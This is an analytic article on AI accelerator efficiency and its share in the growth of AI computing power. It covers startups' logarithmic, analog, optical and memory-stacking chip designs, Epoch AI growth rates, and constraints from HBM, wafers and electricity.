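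The warning fits the years since the H100 better. More silicon and a slightly better process account for a factor of 2.4 in the B200's fivefold gain in peak speed, and 4-bit numbers account for the rest. From the H100 to Rubin, peak performance per watt rose 3.4-fold in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6-fold, or about 12% a year, in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has kept up its pace partly by improving performance in the number formats AI developers now use and neglecting the others.

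Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected 5 nanometres to be the last manufacturing process, but TSMC now makes chips on a 3-nanometre process, which postpones the limit they predicted. Their projection for neural networks covered reprogrammable chips, so it doesn't directly show what they would have predicted for GPUs. But they identified a lasting problem for startups, which is that stable tasks are the safest to build specialised chips for, but designers also run out of improvements on them soonest.

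### Tensordyne's logarithms

Tensordyne, a startup based in California and Germany, wants to replace multiplication with addition, because an adder is smaller than a multiplier and uses less energy. The method works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In base 2, for example, the logarithms of 8 and 32 are 3 and 5, which add up to 8, and 2⁸ is 256, the product of 8 and 32.

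HotHardware's *Tensordyne Claims 8x AI Efficiency Boost Over NVIDIA Using Logarithmic Math* points out that a neural network also has to add the products together, which logarithms make harder. There is no equally simple way to get from 3 and 5 to the logarithm of 8 + 32. The chip therefore converts each product back into an ordinary number before adding it.

The whole-number part of a logarithm is easy to convert because it only shifts the binary digits. For the fractional part, *Tensordyne is making AI compute more efficient using logarithms* gives a common approximation, log₂(1 + x) ≈ x. For example, to multiply 6 by 5, the numbers can be written as 4 × 1.5 and 4 × 1.25, which have approximate logarithms of 2.5 and 2.25. These add up to 4.75, which converts back to 2⁴ × 1.75 = 28 instead of 30. The error can reach 11%.

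More accurate conversion needs more circuitry, which uses up the saving. Tensordyne's chief executive told Investment Reports that lookup tables, an obvious solution, would cancel the gain. According to the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, an improved approximation reduces accuracy by less than 0.1%, and logarithmic arithmetic cuts chip area and power about fourfold.

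A fourfold saving on arithmetic alone would cut an H100's total energy use by only about 16%. Tensordyne therefore also uses the space it saves for memory. Its first data-centre chip, Napier, has 256 megabytes of SRAM as well as 144 gigabytes of HBM. In its white paper, Tensordyne argues that the large SRAM lets the chip perform several operations in a row without writing intermediate results to HBM.

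Tensordyne (2026) claims that a rack of 288 Napiers produces 17 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and 13 times as many tokens per second. The baseline is a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-R1, according to Converge Digest.

Napier's peak speed explains little of the claimed gains. The chip does 2,100 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 300 watts, or 7 trillion per watt, which is twice the GB300's figure but about 28% below Rubin's. *Tensordyne makes a big bet on log math to beat Nvidia* calculates that a full Tensordyne rack has only 1.68 times the peak 8-bit speed of a GB200 rack. The remaining factor of eight or nine would have to come from keeping the arithmetic units busier. This is possible at very high speeds per user, where GPUs leave most of their arithmetic units idle, but unlikely in bulk work.

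The figures come from simulation. Telkom University's *Tensordyne claims massive speed and power improvement over Nvidia* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reported in June that Tensordyne had just sent the design to the factory. Tensordyne expected working systems around the end of 2026 and sales in the second half of 2027. It projects a cost of $11 per million tokens at 1,300 tokens per second per user, on a model with two trillion parameters. Huang has suggested that customers might pay $150 per million tokens at 800 tokens per second, so selling tokens could be profitable even at a much higher cost than Tensordyne projects.

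### Shorter paths to memory

Other startups keep ordinary digital arithmetic and try to reduce the distance data travels. Knight (2026) reports in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* that the second chip from d-Matrix, whose first does arithmetic inside SRAM, will have layers of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, directly beneath the processor. Data will then travel a short distance vertically instead of across the package. If this cut the energy of a read from 5 picojoules per bit to an illustrative 1, reading a 16-bit weight would take 16 picojoules instead of 80. That would save far more energy in decode than eliminating the energy used for arithmetic.

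Euclyd, a Dutch startup, also spreads processing across many places close to the data. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that its first chip, which Samsung made on an 8-nanometre process, has run a complete language model in the lab. A multiplication and addition together used 4.1 picojoules, and Euclyd expects this to fall below 1 picojoule on a 2-nanometre process.

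These figures alone do not show an advantage over Nvidia. At its peak speed, an H100 uses 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, including all the other power the chip draws, and Rubin uses about 0.9. The comparison may be unfair to Euclyd, because IO+ gives no number format and GPUs do not reach their peak speed in practice.

Euclyd's 100-fold gain is an estimate for a rack due to enter full production in 2028, although IO+ first describes it as a gain the chip has demonstrated. The rack would produce 7.68 million tokens per second at 125 kilowatts, or about 61 tokens per joule. IO+ does not name the model, so this figure is hard to interpret. On GPT-OSS 120B, Nvidia's GB200 reached 45 tokens per joule and OpenAI's Jalapeño reached 85. These two results count prompt tokens and include only the chips' rated power.

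### Analog computing

Analog chips can multiply and add inside the memory. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The current through a cell equals its conductance multiplied by the voltage across it. Suppose two cells on the same wire have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The currents are 0.2 and 0.6 microamperes, and the wire carries their sum, 0.8 microamperes. The chip has done two multiplications and an addition without moving the weights out of memory.

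The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert inputs into voltages, then convert the resulting currents back into numbers. One output conversion can serve a whole column of cells, so longer columns use less conversion energy per multiplication. But they also need more precise converters. With 256 cells, 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the sum can be any whole number up to 57,600, which takes 16 bits to represent. An 8-bit converter distinguishes only 256 levels, so it has to round heavily. In precise converters, each extra bit can increase the energy per conversion by a factor of up to four, because halving the noise requires four times the power.

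Writing to such cells is usually slow and imprecise, so they are best for weights that rarely change. Digital circuits still have to handle the key-value cache, which grows with every token. The model's weights also have to fit on the chips, as they do in Groq's first system.

IBM Research built a test chip with 64 analog tiles. It reached 400 billion 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre, more than 15 times the figure for earlier multi-core chips of its kind, but its energy efficiency was only comparable to theirs. An H100, made on a newer process, peaks at about 2,400 billion operations per second per square millimetre.

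TetraMem is closer to a commercial product. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has completed the design of its MLX300 and is aiming for 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt. That would be about 2.6 to 4 times Rubin's 4-bit peak, on a much older manufacturing process. This efficiency is only a target, though TetraMem has validated an earlier chip, the MLX200, in silicon. The MLX300 holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,100 chips. TetraMem intends it for sound, vision and small language models.

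### Optical and probabilistic hardware

Optical chips represent inputs as light, scale each beam's intensity by a weight and use detectors to add the results. The light can cross the chip without charging long wires. But the lasers need power, and the chip has to convert signals between digital and analog and between electricity and light. The weights still come from ordinary memory, so optical arithmetic would not remove the largest use of energy in decoding for a single user.

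The US company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its working optical processor performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, using about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with the H100's peak of 1.4 trillion. Optical links between chips may be a better use of light, because they replace the connections where electrical signals use the most energy.

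Probabilistic hardware is further from current practice. Its circuits use electrical noise to produce random bits and can adjust the chance that each bit is 1. Linked circuits can generate samples from a probability distribution directly, whereas a GPU has to calculate the probabilities and random numbers digitally. Extropic, a US startup, estimated in 2025 that such a chip could use about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU on a simple image-generation task. The estimate relied on simulation and a new kind of model designed for the hardware. It is a poor guide to the energy a transformer would need, because these circuits do not speed up the large matrix multiplications that transformers depend on.

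## How much chip efficiency adds to the growth of compute

AI developers get more computing power each year mainly by buying more chips and getting more performance per dollar. The growth rates that Epoch AI gave in November 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
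| Cost of training | 3.5× | None given |
| Peak computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Peak performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | Since 2023 |

### Splitting the growth

Growth factors multiply. If spending and performance per dollar both doubled in a year, compute would quadruple, and each would have contributed half. Logarithms extend this to unequal factors:

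share of growth from chips = log(growth in performance per dollar) ÷ log(growth in compute)

By this calculation, improved performance per dollar accounts for 25% of the growth in training compute (0.173 ÷ 0.699) and 43% of the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter (0.173 ÷ 0.398). Higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Performance per dollar could be growing by 36% to 66% a year, so its share could be 19% to 31% for training compute and 34% to 55% for chips sold.

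Training costs imply a figure close to 1.49. If compute grows 5-fold a year while its cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys 1.43 times as much training every year. Using a longer trend for compute also changes the chips' share little. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which would raise the share to 27%.

These rates aren't exactly comparable. Blackwell chips supplied most of the measured gain in performance per dollar, but most of the growth in training compute since 2020 came before them. Epoch AI counts the chips sold by their 8-bit speed, but its measure of performance per dollar also counts Blackwell's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Without the adjustment for inflation, performance per dollar would have grown by 45% a year.

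The contribution of better chips varied widely around this average from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to chip spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by only 23% in 2024, so better chips contributed about a sixth of that year's growth in computing power. In 2025 it rose by 91% while spending rose by 63%, so better chips contributed more than half. The 2024 rise in spending is slightly overstated because the data for some manufacturers begin that year.

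Training compute has also grown faster than the performance of the machines developers train on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Developers must therefore have increased training compute in other ways too, such as longer runs and lower numerical precision.

This can't continue indefinitely. If a training run uses 1% of a year's new computing power, and the needs of such runs grow 5-fold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, a single run would need a whole year's supply in less than seven years.

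### If spending stops growing

If spending on chips stayed constant, the computing power bought each year would still grow by 49%. After five years, buyers would get 7 times as much computing power per year as today, compared with 98 times at the current growth rate.

Growth in the installed stock would slow more gradually, because chips last for several years. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips were retired, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year of constant spending, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Growth would then keep falling towards 49% a year.

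Spending will probably have to slow at some point. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Amodei and Hernandez gave that figure for the whole world's hardware spending in 2018, when they argued that AI budgets had plenty of room to rise. The annual growth factors for chips sold (2.5) and performance per dollar (1.49) imply that chip spending grows by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.49, or 1.68, a year. If all AI investment grew that fast for another five years, it would reach about $13 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's current economic output.

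A single developer can grow faster than the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. If both companies also got 49% more computing power per dollar each year, their total computing power would grow about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively.

### A one-time gain

If every buyer switched at once to a chip with ten times the performance per dollar, the gain would equal about 17 months of growth in training compute, at fivefold growth a year (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). The table gives the same calculation for other gains and for chip sales, which grow more slowly.

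| One-time gain, fully adopted | Months of growth in training compute | Months of growth in chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3 | 5 |
| 3× | 8 | 14 |
| 10× | 17 | 30 |
| 20× | 22 | 39 |

The 20-fold gain that Etched claimed in 2024 would equal less than two years of growth in training compute at the trend rate, even if it applied to every kind of work. The 1.5-fold gains that independent tests more often support equal a few months of that growth.

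Partial adoption reduces the effect much further. If a chip offers G times the performance per dollar of the others and takes a share s of spending, then

average performance per dollar = 1 + s × (G − 1)

If a chip provides twice as much compute per dollar as other chips and takes 10% of spending, it raises average compute per dollar by 10%. GPUs normally improve that much in about three months. To add to growth again the next year, the chip would have to take a larger share of spending or improve faster than competing chips.

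In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of the spending in Epoch AI's data and raised average performance per dollar by about 7%. But Nvidia's higher margin probably makes their performance per dollar, relative to GPUs, about twice what it would be at equal margins. At equal margins, the two chips would have offered about 1.2 times the performance per dollar of the others instead of 2.4 times, and would have accounted for about 9% of spending. Their design and manufacture therefore raised the average by only about 2%.

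### The startups' share

Epoch AI does not track Groq or Cerebras, so any estimate of the startups' share depends on revenue and contracts. Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million equals about 0.3% of the $196 billion that buyers spent on the chips Epoch AI does track. This figure overstates Cerebras's share because its revenue also includes whole systems and cloud services.

Cerebras expects core revenue of up to $960 million in 2026. Adding all of Etched's signed contracts, including those it will deliver later, brings the total to about $2 billion. That would be 0.6% of spending on the tracked chips if that spending rises by 63% again, to about $320 billion. Groq and most smaller startups, whose sales are unknown, would together need to sell more than four times as much as Cerebras to bring the share to 2%.

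The result is similar when measured by computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips required more than 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, the total stock of computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 10 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents would have been added in 2025.

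OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts from 2026 to 2028, with a combined peak speed equal to that of at most about 270,000 H100s. If the world adds as much computing power in each of those years as it did in 2025, the contract would supply about 0.9% of the three-year total of additions. If annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it would supply about 0.1%.

The contract's share of electricity is larger, at roughly 1% to 4%, because the wafers do less arithmetic per watt. This range assumes that buyers added 6 gigawatts of chips in 2025 and that performance per watt improves by 35% a year.

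The same contract is much larger, however, when measured by memory bandwidth. About 17,000 CS-4 wafers could read their SRAM at a combined 730 million terabytes per second, about ten times the 70 million that Epoch AI estimates for all the HBM in AI chips shipped since 2022. In practice, Cerebras can use only a small part of this bandwidth, about 2% in the 2024 test of Llama 70B. The wafers would also hold only as much data as about 37 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Still, a startup with less than 1% of the world's computing power could supply a large share of the world's very fast AI replies.

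### Factories, memory and electricity

Money isn't the only limit on how much computing power the world can add. Chips also need wafers, and most need HBM and advanced packaging. Data centres then need electricity to run them. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

new compute = the smallest of
- budget × performance per dollar
- electricity × performance per watt
- wafers × performance per wafer
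- HBM × performance per gigabyte of HBM

A chip with better performance per dollar adds nothing if its buyers have run out of electricity.

HBM has recently been one of the tightest limits. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of all the HBM produced in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. AI companies can therefore no longer get much more HBM by outbidding other users, and further growth depends on memory makers expanding production.

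Electricity limits growth differently, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Performance per watt improves by 30% to 40% a year, so an operator who orders chips when the site is nearly ready gets about 1.7 to 2 times as much computing power from it as with the chips on sale when construction began.

The next example shows how a power limit can change the choice of chip. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a 100-megawatt site can run chips rated at 50 megawatts in total. The example uses Google's and Amazon's own costs for their chips and, for the GB300, an assumed price of about $42,000, which Epoch AI's figures imply.

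| | Trainium2 | GB300 | TPU v6e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the site | 100,000 | 36,000 | 132,000 |
| Peak 8-bit speed in H100-equivalents | 67,000 | 89,000 | 122,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $6,000 | $17,000 | $4,400 |

Trainium2 costs about a third as much as the GB300 for the same peak speed, so a company short of money would choose it. The GB300 gets a third more computing power from the same electricity supply, and a company short of electricity might prefer it for that reason. The extra computing power costs about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so choosing the GB300 makes sense only if customers will pay a great deal for that computing power. The TPU v6e beats both chips, but Google kept nearly all its chips in its own data centres until 2026.

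GPUs deliver more performance per wafer than Cerebras's chips. A wafer has room for about 63 H100s, which together could do about 125,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second if none were defective. A WSE-3, which uses a whole wafer made on a comparable process, does 15,600 trillion. If TSMC's wafers are the scarcest input, every wafer that goes to Cerebras instead of Nvidia reduces the world's peak computing power.

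The answer changes if HBM or packaging is scarcer than wafers. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that a shortage of HBM does not limit SRAM designs such as Groq's and Cerebras's. When GPU makers can't get enough memory, an SRAM chip made from a spare wafer adds computing power that would not otherwise exist. Groq's first chip also used an older process, so it did not compete with Nvidia for the most advanced wafers.

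However, SRAM takes up far more silicon. A wafer yields at most about 30 Blackwell GPUs, which hold around 8,600 gigabytes in their HBM. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so Cerebras needs nearly 200 times as many processor wafers to store the same model. SRAM designs could help during a temporary shortage of HBM, but they still need electricity, and using them for most AI work would soon lead to a shortage of advanced wafers.

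### The Inference Performance Index

Peak speed understates how quickly the world's capacity to run models has grown. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI uses to correct for this. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data to estimate the growth in capacity for long sessions with AI agents. Peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold that year. The difference matters because agents now generate most inference traffic, according to Quilici and colleagues.

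The main hardware change of the period was the move from servers with eight H100s to racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The GB300 has a 25-fold lead over the H100 on the index. Faster memory accounts for a factor of 2.4 and linking 72 chips instead of eight for a factor of 1.9, which together make 4.6. The remaining factor of about 5.5 probably comes mainly from 4-bit weights and from having 3.5 times as much memory per chip, which allows larger batches. This split is rough because the effects overlap.

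Two measurements support this explanation. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that the GB300 achieved a 20-fold gain over the H100's generation on a separate benchmark for agents. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (Wing VC, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis tests of the B200 running DeepSeek R1, in which the same chip produced 4.4 times as many tokens per second in a rack of 72 GPUs (4,130 per GPU) as in an eight-GPU server (941 per GPU).

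The shift to Blackwell racks is also large enough to explain the worldwide gap. At the end of 2025, GB200 and GB300 chips provided roughly 40% of the world's peak computing power. Suppose that Blackwell racks have ten times as much capacity for agents per unit of peak speed as all other chips. The starting capacity is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6

If buyers raise total peak speed 2.6-fold and buy only Blackwell racks, they add 1.6 × 10 = 16 units of capacity. The total rises from 4.6 to 20.6, or about 4.5-fold, which is very close to Li's figure. Buyers also bought TPUs and other chips, so the match is partly luck. Rubin contributed little, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

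By this measure, better hardware contributes much more to growth. If spending grew by a factor of 1.68, each dollar bought about 2.7 times as much capacity for agents as a year earlier, and better hardware accounted for about two-thirds of the growth. But much of this gain came from a one-time switch to rack-scale systems.

### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate is 20 billion output tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Potential demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, so the chips could meet all of it with short prompts but perhaps not with long ones.

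Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year, and a one-time tenfold gain in chip efficiency would cover the difference for about two years. The demand figures are very uncertain because they mix tokens from large and small models. Developers can also meet demand by giving customers smaller models that are as good as last year's large ones.

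The 3.4-fold figure is lower than Li's 4.6. The earlier estimate did not model the links between chips separately, so it probably missed much of the gain from larger racks.

Software could also increase supply without new chips. Epoch AI fitted its model to test results and found that Nvidia's systems used about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their memory bandwidth. Using 60% of the bandwidth would nearly double output when decoding is the bottleneck. Wing VC reports that three changes to an open-source program made AMD's MI355X 19 times as fast on one model between February and May 2026. Gains that large are possible mostly because the earlier software used the chip badly.

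### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation. Researchers use "effective compute" to mean physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms. If a company has five times as much compute as last year and its algorithms need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study co-written by Neil Thompson of MIT, found that the price of reaching a given score on several kinds of benchmark fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. It attributes the fall to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that such prices have fallen faster than those of any earlier transformative technology.

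If hardware contributed 1.49-fold a year, competition and algorithms together contributed between 3.4-fold and 6.7-fold. If that range also applied to training, where physical compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute would grow between 17-fold and 34-fold a year. Chip efficiency would then account for 11% to 14% of the growth, and a tenfold efficiency gain, once fully adopted, would equal 8 to 10 months of growth. These figures probably overstate the role of algorithms, because lower profit margins also reduce prices. Training algorithms may also improve at a different rate than the price of running models falls.

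Evidence from inside an AI company also suggests that algorithms have mattered more than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The highest public estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

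Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If estimates for other developers are also too high, training compute may have grown less than 5-fold a year, and chip efficiency would account for more than a quarter of that growth.

A training run of this size, 10²⁶ operations, would take about 85 million hours of H100 time at a third of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, and would cost about $170 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 1% of the close to $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. Most of the rest presumably pays for research experiments and for serving customers.

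Chip efficiency could matter more than its share of training compute suggests. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. If cheaper chips let them run more experiments, some of the progress attributed to algorithms in this calculation would have come from better hardware.
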